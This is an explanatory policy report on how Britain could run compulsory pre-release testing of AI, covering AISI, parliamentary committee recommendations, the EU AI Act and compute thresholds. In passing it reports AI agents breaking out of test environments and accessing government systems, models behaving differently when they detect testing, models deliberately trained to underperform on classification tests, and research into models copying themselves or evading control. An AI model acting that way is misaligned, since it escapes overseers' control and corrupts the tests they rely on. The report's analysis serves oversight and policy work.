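# Testing high-risk and high-impact AI before release: what a testing regime requires and which British regulators could run it

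## What pre-deployment testing is and how Britain divides the work

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI system against stated requirements before anyone releases or uses it. The requirements may concern accuracy (such as how often a tool for reading scans misses a tumour), fairness between groups of people, resistance to attack, or how much a system would help someone planning a crime. Other products already undergo such checks, and the maker of a medical device, for instance, must show that the device meets legal requirements before selling it.

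Britain has no general law that requires anything similar of AI. Developers test their own products, a government institute tests some of the most capable ones by agreement, and sector regulators apply existing law. How far these bodies could run a compulsory regime depends on what each is allowed to examine, and in particular on whether that is a model or a system.

### Models and systems

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Training on data sets their values. A system is the product that people use. It contains one or more models and whatever the builder has added, such as standing instructions, a database to look things up in, access to other software, filters on inputs and outputs, and often a member of staff who checks the results. Some systems use a model made for a single job, such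 as scoring loan applications. Many newer ones use a general-purpose model, which British official papers often call a foundation model. It can do many kinds of task, and one company trains it while many others build it into their products.

Testing a model on its own does not cover how it will be used. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology white paper (a statement of government policy) on which the British approach rests, contrasts a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop with a similar one used as part of a medical diagnosis. The same model could run both. If it misread one message in fifty, the shop would annoy some customers, while the hospital would send home patients who should have stayed.

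The builder's additions can also create hazards that the model did not have. In another of the white paper's hypothetical cases, an assistant finds a dangerous activity on the internet and recommends it without the context given on the original page, and the user tries it and gets hurt. Testing only the model, without web access, would not have revealed that failure.

A good test result for a system does not establish that the underlying model is safe. A medical tool may pass every clinical test because its builder has confined it to clinical questions. Those tests don't show how the model will behave for another customer with other instructions, or for someone who has downloaded it and removed the filters. The developer may also replace the model in a finished product, so that the old test results describe a version no longer in use. A regime that covers both models and systems has to reach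 the companies that train models as well as those that build or run systems, and they are often in different countries.

### High-risk and high-impact

A high-risk system is one whose intended use could seriously harm health, safety or rights. One example is a tool that assesses the creditworthiness of loan applicants. If its training data are incomplete or biased, the lender may offer people different terms according to their race or gender. The harm falls on the applicants the tool assesses, so a tester who knows lending can say beforehand what to look for.

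A high-impact system is one whose failure or misuse could do very large or widespread harm, whatever its maker intended. The usual example is a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A company may build one to help programmers, but a model that is good at analysing software may also be good at breaking into it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned in 2023 that language models let hackers with little technical skill produce phishing campaigns that deliver malware. Because a frontier model has no single intended use, testers have to start from what people could get it to do.

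Some systems are both high-risk and high-impact. An automated triage service that every patient in the country had to use before seeing a doctor would be high-risk because its intended use directly affects each patient's health, and high-impact because one fault would affect every surgery at once.

Neither "high-risk" nor "high-impact" AI is a legal category in the British framework. The white paper's policy was not to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies, on the grounds that even critical infrastructure includes harmless uses of AI, such as detecting superficial scratches on machinery.

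### The white paper of March 2023

Ministers in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government chose to regulate the use of AI and leave the technology as such alone. They asked existing regulators to apply five principles, each within its own remit:

- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life, and the organisations responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
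- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn how, when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that matches the risk.
- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from research to use.
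- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

In the white paper's explanation of the safety principle, the department wrote that regulators may need companies to "regularly test or carry out due diligence on" how a system functions and how secure it is. The white paper left each regulator to work out which tests to require, at what stage, and what results to require.

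In the white paper's example of what "within its own remit" means in practice, a fictional insurer wants to set premiums with a new algorithm. Data protection law applies because the algorithm uses personal data. Equality law, consumer law and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 also apply. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hoped that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, for data protection), the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would issue joint guidance, so that the firm could find out in one place what it had to do. None of the three regulators would be responsible for the algorithm as a whole.

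The department rejected a new AI regulator because it "would introduce complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of the existing ones. The white paper also includes much of the evidence against this choice. Companies had complained of conflicting requirements and of gaps. Some regulators had little AI expertise, and others might stretch their remits to fill perceived gaps. Self-driving cars had already exposed a gap, because road safety law worked by licensing human drivers and no regulator had a mandate to deal with software that did the driving. The department's answer was to support regulators with central monitoring and coordinating functions inside government. However, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) includes a call for a single AI regulator.

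The government issued the principles on a non-statutory basis, so a company that disregarded them broke no law by doing so. Companies were still bound by legislation that already applied to them, such as the Equality Act 2010 or the rules on product safety. Ministers expected to add a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, once there was parliamentary time and if monitoring showed a need. A regulator would have had to show that it had taken the principles into account, but could then have decided that its field needed no action. The duty would have placed no new obligations on developers. Some regulators had meanwhile told the department that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles at all. A British regulator can therefore compel a test only where some other statute gives it the power.

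The Labour government, in office since 2024, has kept this arrangement, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer in February 2026 that, for "the vast majority" of systems, regulation should apply where organisations put the AI to use (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This approach suits high-risk systems, where the regulator knows the field, but it suits frontier models badly because they exist before anyone has settled on a use. Frontier models are presumably the exceptions that the phrase "vast majority" allows for.

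The government has since become less sure that existing law is enough. "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", a spokesperson told Business Quarter in September (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that by December ministers had decided to seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated law at home.

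### The AI Security Institute and the end of the science department

The AI Security Institute (AISI) covers the frontier models that no field regulator does. It is a research organisation inside central government, which set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. In mid-2026 AISI reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It described its work as testing leading AI systems before and after launch, informing policymakers and looking for remedies. Its researchers examine questions such as how much a model can assist with a cyber attack, how well safeguards against misuse hold, and whether a model can copy itself or evade human control.

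AISI has no regulatory powers. It tests models because their developers agree to it, and when it finds a serious fault it can tell the developer and ministers but cannot order a delay. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) opens with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which had four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament created it because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without people able to enforce them. Narayan concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. AISI is an odd fit for the comparison, because the Act of 1833 gave the inspectors power to enter mills and make rules, while AISI has expertise but no such powers.

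Until July 2026 AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had also published the white paper and run AI policy. Andy Burnham abolished the department when he became Prime Minister that month. An official notice on its old web page, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, lists three successors: the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and coordinates government; an enlarged culture department; and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

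The AI Security Institute (AISI) is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to its page on the government website. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), lists AISI among the responsibilities the department would take over, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. A press release of the same week, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, specifies that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that brings together No. 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions.

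AI policy did not move with it. The official list of the minister's duties, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, puts "AI policy" under BIST, and AI strategy, a new AI Taskforce and AISI under the Cabinet Office. Narayan holds a joint post in both. The distinction between policy and strategy looks slight in practice. When the chair of the Commons committee that scrutinises BIST asked about AI regulation in September 2026, Narayan (2026) replied on Cabinet Office letterhead that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Online safety went to the culture department. Anyone drafting a testing law would find the policy officials in one department and the government's testers in another, with one minister covering both.

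### Approving, supervising and advising

British public bodies that deal with AI differ in what they can do just before a product goes on sale.

Approving regulators control entry to a market. A manufacturer may not sell a product until it has shown that the product meets legal requirements. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, although state-authorised private organisations called approved bodies carry out much of the assessment. In 2022 the MHRA published a roadmap on how the device rules apply to AI and other software. Approving regulators already have a legal process for testing products before release, but they cover only the products that the law assigns to them. A chatbot that its maker does not sell for a medical purpose is therefore outside the MHRA's remit, even if many people ask it about chest pains.

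Supervising regulators oversee how organisations behave. The FCA does this for financial firms, Ofcom for online services, the ICO for anyone who handles personal data and the EHRC for compliance with equality law. A lender can usually start using a new credit-scoring system without showing it to any of them. They publish guidance, ask questions, investigate and, in some cases, impose penalties when a firm has broken the law. A firm that expects questions later has a reason to test before release, but the strength of that reason depends on how seriously the firm takes the threat of enforcement. *Part 1*, an overview by the law firm RPC, describes the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 as moving regulators away from enforcement and towards promoting AI innovation in their sectors, which is unlikely to strengthen that threat.

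AISI only tests and advises. It works on models rather than products in a particular field, and its findings have no legal effect.

All three kinds of body could be involved in the national triage service imagined above. If the law counted the software as a medical device, its maker would have to meet the device rules before selling it. The ICO could investigate how the service used patients' records, and the EHRC could investigate whether it gave some groups worse advice than others, though both would most likely do so after the service had launched. AISI might have tested the underlying model months earlier for its usefulness in cyber attacks, with no reason to check whether it could recognise a stroke. Unless someone were responsible for combining these findings, every body could do its own job properly and the service could still launch with a fault that none of them had looked for.

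### The tasks of a testing regime

A government that wanted a compulsory regime would have to do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Decide whether to compel testing or leave it to agreement.
2. Choose which systems must undergo it.
3. Set the tests, and the pass marks that a system must reach before release.
4. Get access to the model or system, and test it safely.
5. Assign the work among regulators and coordinate it from the centre.
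6. Find competent testers and pay them.
7. Turn the results into a decision to release, delay or withdraw.

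## Deciding whether testing should be compulsory

At present a developer can refuse to let the British government test a frontier model and release it anyway. Parliament could require developers to test their own products and keep the results or, more strictly, to give an independent tester access. The strictest option is prior approval, under which a company may not release a product until an official body agrees. Politicians often speak of "mandatory testing" without saying which of these they mean, although an objection to prior approval may be a weak objection to compulsory independent testing.

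### British policy since 2024

The Conservative government that wrote the 2023 white paper expected to need binding rules eventually. Its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation set out when it would consider imposing them on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers would have to conclude that existing safeguards were inadequate and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and be confident that a law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition. They gave no date and no way of measuring whether these conditions were met, so they could keep deciding that it was too early to legislate.

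In its campaign for the July 2024 general election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's planned laws, repeated the aim in vaguer terms and included no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. In September 2026 it reported that a draft law on pre-release testing had lapsed.

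### The human rights committee's case for prior approval

Two parliamentary committees called for legislation in the autumn of 2026. They started from different dangers, which correspond roughly to high-risk and high-impact systems.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, examined how AI affects the people it is used on. For *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, the committee took more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. It heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It called the law that might apply to such systems "patchy and confused".

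The committee found that people often don't know that an AI system has affected them, and that nobody may be able to explain why the system produced a given result. This affects the choice between testing systems before release and punishing failures afterwards. A prisoner who does not know that software raised his risk score will not complain about it, and a regulator that waits for complaints will not hear of the fault. One system can also repeat the same error across thousands of cases before anyone notices. The committee listed pre-market evaluation and testing by regulators among the weaknesses in existing protection.

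It recommends that the government regulate according to risk, by banning the most dangerous uses, requiring prior approval for high-risk activities and placing due diligence duties on companies. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports 20 recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions. Prior approval might require a company selling the prison software to show, before any prison could use it, how often it misjudged prisoners of each ethnic group.

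The committee would also put responsibility for harm on whoever is best able to prevent it, which will often be the developer. It found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to find faults. For example, a local council that buys a system for screening benefit claims cannot inspect the training data.

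This scheme works well for a product with a known use, which a frontier model lacks.

The government's reply was due by 14 November. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), a group of organisations and experts complained to the Prime Minister on 1 December that the reply had still not appeared.

### The business committee's ten gaps

The Commons business committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, examined frontier models. Its inquiry opened in October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. Members then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

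In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, members praised AISI's work as "invaluable" and argued that it rested on too little. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps in the British framework:

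1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The state has no statutory power to get access to a model.
3. Developers' claims about safety lack independent verification.
4. Controls on training a model, containing it and using it inside the company are insufficient.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
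7. Public bodies lack powers to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards for releases that cannot be undone are insufficient.
9. Liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Filling only one of these gaps would achieve little. If Parliament gave AISI only the right to examine every frontier model, its testers might find one that could plan an attack on a water company. The developer could then argue that the risk was acceptable, because the law would not define an acceptable level, and could release the model during the dispute, because nobody would have the power to halt deployment.

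The fourth gap is that a check just before public release comes too late for a model that causes damage while its developer is still training it or using it in-house. The committee noted that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A law aimed at damage before release would have to treat a developer's own first use of a model as a kind of deployment.

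The committee recommended a Bill and a regulator separate from AISI. It did not expect testing rules alone to be enough, and also proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention.

Members argued that all this would support growth, because people and businesses will not adopt technology they distrust. They cited OECD estimates that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, which they put at up to £38 billion of extra output annually. Those figures estimate what widespread adoption might be worth, but not how much adoption depends on trust or how much a testing law would increase it.

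### The government's position in December 2026

The argument became public on 5 December, when Blaise Metreweli, the chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), spoke at the Doha Forum in Qatar. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she asked developers in both the United States and China to let independent outsiders test their models before releasing them. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said. This applies most literally to open-weight models, which she included in her request, because a developer cannot delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

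Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected a legal duty the next day in a BBC interview. He said the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and as a result "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that he also said no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules but no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players but no rules. He also defended Britain's reliance on sector regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

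Metreweli wanted independent testing to become normal practice among developers, and Reynolds opposed a British statute that would require it. These positions do not strictly contradict each other. The disagreement is over whether developers will adopt the practice voluntarily.

The government's alternative is the Manchester Compact, an international agreement that Burnham wants to negotiate while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. His plans cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and he has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the talks finish, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States and China are both members, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Even if Burnham got everything he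 wanted, Parliament would probably still have to pass a testing law to put the agreement into effect in Britain.

### What developers have asked for

Developers have taken different positions on compulsory testing, and some have changed theirs. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for independent audits and for an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw those licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

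In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a milder law that would have required the largest developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of the tests they had run on each model. Each developer would still have chosen its own tests and decided whether to release. This would have made existing good practice a legal minimum, whereas Altman's first proposal was close to prior approval. A minister who says that the industry supports regulation could therefore be referring to either proposal.

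### Access that a developer can withdraw

Voluntary agreements tend to fail when testing matters most, because a developer has more reason to refuse AISI when it expects an embarrassing result or when a competitor is about to launch. AISI did not have access to some new models in 2026. Voluntary testing also penalises careful companies. If one company waits three weeks for government testers and its rival does not, the rival reaches customers first. A legal duty would impose the same wait on both.

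Opponents of compulsory testing argue that it could leave testers with less access than they have now. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. This fear is plausible because engineers may talk freely about a model's weaknesses to researchers who cannot punish them, but may hand over only what the law demands once a fine is possible.

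The business committee's proposal to keep the regulator separate from AISI partly addresses this concern. Britain already has a similar division in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates the causes of crashes without apportioning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. The separation would be harder to maintain for AI, because a regulator deciding whether a model may go on sale would need to know what AISI had found, and developers would realise this. Parliament would have to specify which findings AISI must pass on, and would still need to create a legal right of access to the models of developers who stopped cooperating.

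### Developers abroad and products withheld

Reynolds's objection combines a claim about jurisdiction with a prediction about what companies would do. Britain cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco, and the business committee accepted much of the claim about jurisdiction, noting that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

Parliament can, however, set conditions for products sold in Britain, wherever they come from. Constantin reported that Byrne made this point in reply to Reynolds. Product law has long worked this way. A foreign manufacturer of heart monitors, for example, must meet British requirements to sell in Britain. Most organisations get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so Parliament could usually place a duty on the seller.

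Open-weight models are the exception, because a British company can download a Chinese one even if nobody sells it in Britain. The law could still apply to a company that builds a product on the model, but that company would have to take responsibility for a model it did not make, an arrangement the human rights committee wanted to end.

Some evidence, mostly from privacy and competition disputes in the European Union, supports the prediction that companies would withhold products. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The company restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 because of questions from the Irish regulator, then launched it in July. Meta withheld its models for longer. In 2024 it declined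 to license companies based in the EU to use its new open-weight models that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

In the Italian and Irish cases, the companies made changes and came back within weeks. Britain might do less well, because a company would lose less by staying away from a country of about 69 million people than from the EU, with its 450 million. Delays also do more harm than they used to. If the newest models are the best at finding flaws in software and a country gets them two months late, its defenders may have worse tools than attackers elsewhere during that time. Reynolds made a similar point when he argued that restrictive laws could deny Britain the technology it needs to address the risks.

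How much this point matters depends on what the law requires. Prior approval with no deadline would give an American company a good reason to launch in Britain last. A duty to give AISI the model a few weeks before release, with no power to prolong the wait unless the testers found something serious, would give it much less reason to do so. Reynolds spoke of laws that slow or restrict AI development, and a short testing period would do little to slow or restrict it. Companies could comply more easily still if Britain accepted tests by trusted foreign bodies, so that developers did not have to repeat them in every country.

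### Tests that may give false assurance

Compulsory testing is of little use if passing is weak evidence that a model is safe. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), explains that researchers still disagree about what the risks from AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

Even a well-designed test cannot show that a model will never fail. Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model give dangerous instructions and never succeed. If the attempts are independent and typical of real use, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A service that received a million such requests a day could therefore fail up to about 10,000 times a day. Customers who saw an official certificate would be unlikely to realise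 this, and the developer might use the certificate as a defence in court.

This is a good argument against issuing certificates for frontier models at present, but a much weaker one against testing them. Testers learn more from finding a dangerous ability than from failing to find one. When AISI reported that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test within five hours, defenders learned something useful, even if the test missed other abilities. A law could require developers to give testers access and disclose the results without requiring anyone to certify a model as safe.

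This difficulty is smaller for many high-risk systems. For example, a missed tumour is a clear failure, and testers can count how many tumours a scan-reading tool misses on images that specialists have already checked. A pass mark is defensible now in such cases.

According to *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026), Narayan has stressed that testing is not enough and that countries must strengthen their defences. Few supporters of compulsory testing would disagree, since a hospital that has tested its software still needs staff who can work when the software fails.

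### The cost to small firms

Much of the cost of a test does not depend on the size of the company. A hypothetical £200,000 assessment would take a fifth of the annual revenue of a firm that earned £1 million, but 0.002 per cent of the revenue of one that earned £10 billion. Large developers also already have lawyers and test engineers, so a badly designed regime could protect them from smaller competitors.

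Exempting small developers is fairly simple for frontier models, because few small firms can afford to train one. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have exempted developers below a size threshold, with suggested figures of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital investment. A size threshold does not work for high-risk systems, because even a three-person company can write triage software that sends home a patient with a heart attack.

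Subsidising such a company's tests would be a safer way to help it than granting an exemption. So would requiring the developer of the underlying model to test it properly and share the results with customers. At present, every small firm that builds on a general-purpose model must either investigate the model itself or trust the developer's description. If the developer tested the model once for all its customers, each small firm could test only what it had added.

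### The precedents in medicines and aviation

Business Quarter reported that Metreweli compared independent testing of AI with the safety assessments required in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Companies in both industries accept compulsory testing and still develop new products. Drug companies test a medicine on progressively larger groups of people before a regulator decides whether they may sell it. Aircraft manufacturers must show that a new design meets detailed airworthiness standards before it can carry passengers.

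The comparison is less reassuring for AI because a medicine has a stated use and a fixed composition, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses and its developer may update it every few weeks. Drug trials take years, and several generations of models would be released and replaced in that time. Aviation also provides a warning about letting companies assess their own products. American regulators left much of the assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff before certifying it, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

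Britain's present position on AI testing is closer to the early years of medicines regulation than to the finished system. When thalidomide went on sale in Britain in 1958, companies could sell new drugs without an independent safety check. The drug caused severe birth defects, and its distributor withdrew it in 1961. The government then set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which began work in 1964 with no legal powers. It relied on a promise by the industry's trade associations that their members would not market a drug against its advice. Parliament replaced this voluntary system with compulsory licensing in the Medicines Act 1968, and the licensing rules took effect in 1971.

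The voluntary committee gave officials several years to learn how to assess drugs before they had to make binding decisions. AISI has had three years of similar practice with frontier models, but without an industry-wide promise to follow its advice. Britain could reasonably begin by requiring frontier developers to admit testers and disclose results, and by creating a power to delay release when testers find a specific and serious danger. Full prior approval could wait until the tests are good enough to support it. There is much less reason to delay it for high-risk systems in fields such as medicine, where testers already know how to recognise failure.

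## Choosing which systems must be tested

A law that treats frontier models differently from high-risk systems has to define both in terms a developer can apply before release. Lawmakers have defined these categories by a system's intended use, the computing power used to train it, what it can do in tests, and how seriously it could affect people. Much of the detail below comes from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024, which combines several of these criteria.

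### Intended use: the EU's high-risk list

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (Smuha, 2025) describes the AI Act as essentially product safety law. A system can be high-risk because its intended use is on a list, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an independent body to assess, as with many medical devices.

The list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entries within each area are quite narrow. Those under essential services include credit scoring, emergency patient triage, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The list would therefore cover the fictional insurer in the British white paper if it sold life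 insurance, but not if it sold car insurance.

Some systems with a listed use are harmless, so the Act provides exemptions. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is exempt if it poses no significant risk and only does a narrow procedural task, improves a person's finished work, checks for departures from past decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. A program that converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify. No exemption applies to a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or reliability. A tool that ranks applicants is therefore high-risk, even if a shop uses it to choose among six people for a Saturday job.

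The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, having a person check a system's output doesn't change whether the system counts as high-risk. One reason to apply this rule even to a tool that a doctor always supervises is that a tired doctor may accept whatever the tool suggests.

Developers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt, but they must record their reasons and enter the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the EU's legislators kept it in a simpler form. They were right to keep it, because regulators need to know about exemptions to check them.

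A developer can also keep a product off the list by redesigning it slightly. In the European Commission's draft examples, a public system that invites people to breast screening is high-risk if it also evaluates whether they are eligible. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care generally falls outside that entry, even though a woman it wrongly overlooks also gets no invitation.

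The list will become outdated as new uses appear. For example, it does not include companion chatbots. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without a new Act, but the 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

### The EU's delayed timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

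Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole product line once the company has lawfully sold a single unit. A company could sell one copy of a CV-sorting tool on 1 December 2027 and go on selling identical copies for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A British law could avoid a rush to beat the deadline by setting a date by which every existing product must comply.

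The amending law also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on when AI systems are high-risk by February 2026. It issued a draft on 19 May and consulted on it until 23 June. The guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects regulators to use them as a benchmark.

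### Computing power used in training

Frontier models have no single intended use, so lawmakers most often classify them by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

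For most language models, a rough estimate of the operations needed is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the EU threshold. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, above the EU threshold but below California's.

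This rule is easy to apply because a developer can predict the figure before training starts and nobody has to run a test. However, the figure measures effort rather than danger. A developer that spends heavily on training with poor data may produce a mediocre model that still exceeds the threshold. The AI Act allows for this by letting a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its high capabilities, after which the Commission decides (EY, 2025).

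The rule misses small models with a dangerous speciality, and it will miss more of them as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in two years and no longer exceed the EU threshold. Meanwhile, companies with more chips will train many ordinary models that exceed it. The first trend is a reason to lower the threshold and the second is a reason to raise it, so no single number will work for long. The Commission can change the figure, but it was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

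A developer can stay below a training-compute threshold by stopping training just short of it and using more computation when the model answers questions. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, in which case the law has to specify whether the computation used to train the large model counts towards the small model's total.

### Measured capability

Choosing models by what they can do would be more logical. The AI Act does this in principle. Its criterion is whether a model has high-impact capabilities when assessed with suitable tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and exceeding the 10²⁵ figure only creates a presumption that it does. But Article 51 doesn't specify a benchmark or a score.

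The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard keeps up with progress, but a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus in 2026 might no longer qualify in 2029 because newer models were better, even though it would be just as dangerous. A fixed standard, such as being able to guide a novice through a particular laboratory procedure, would avoid this. It would eventually cover a great many models, but they would all have the ability that worried the lawmakers.

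Capability tests also overestimate some models and underestimate others. A model that does well in a biology exam may be of little help in a laboratory. A model may also do badly because the tester gave it poor instructions or no access to software it needed. A developer that runs its own tests has an incentive not to try very hard to find out what its model can do. It could even train the model to do badly on the questions that determine the model's legal status.

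Another problem is that someone has to test a model to find out whether testing is compulsory. A workable law could require a short screening test for every model above a fairly low computing threshold, and the full set of tests only for models that scored highly on it.

The European Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Developers therefore cannot easily avoid the rules by keeping a model just below the threshold. However, companies cannot be sure whether their models will be designated,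 and the Commission must already know about a model to designate it.

### Severity and scale: South Korea's "high-impact" category

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Its term "high-impact" means roughly what this report calls "high-risk". The Act sets separate safety duties for frontier models.

The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) explains the definition as a two-step test. The system must operate in a listed area, and it must be likely to endanger or seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?* lists energy, health care, medical devices and employment decisions among the areas. According to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence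 and Establishment of Trust*, the government can add other areas by decree if they significantly affect the same interests.

The second step should exclude many harmless systems that a list alone would include. Software that books hospital appointments, for example, operates in health care but rarely puts anyone's life at risk. But the step also creates uncertainty. Under the ministry's guidelines, companies must weigh how essential the affected rights are and how far the system increases the risk, and may also consider its benefits and social acceptability. Two honest companies with the same product could reach different answers, and a less honest one could describe its software as merely advisory. Companies that are unsure can ask the science ministry for a ruling.

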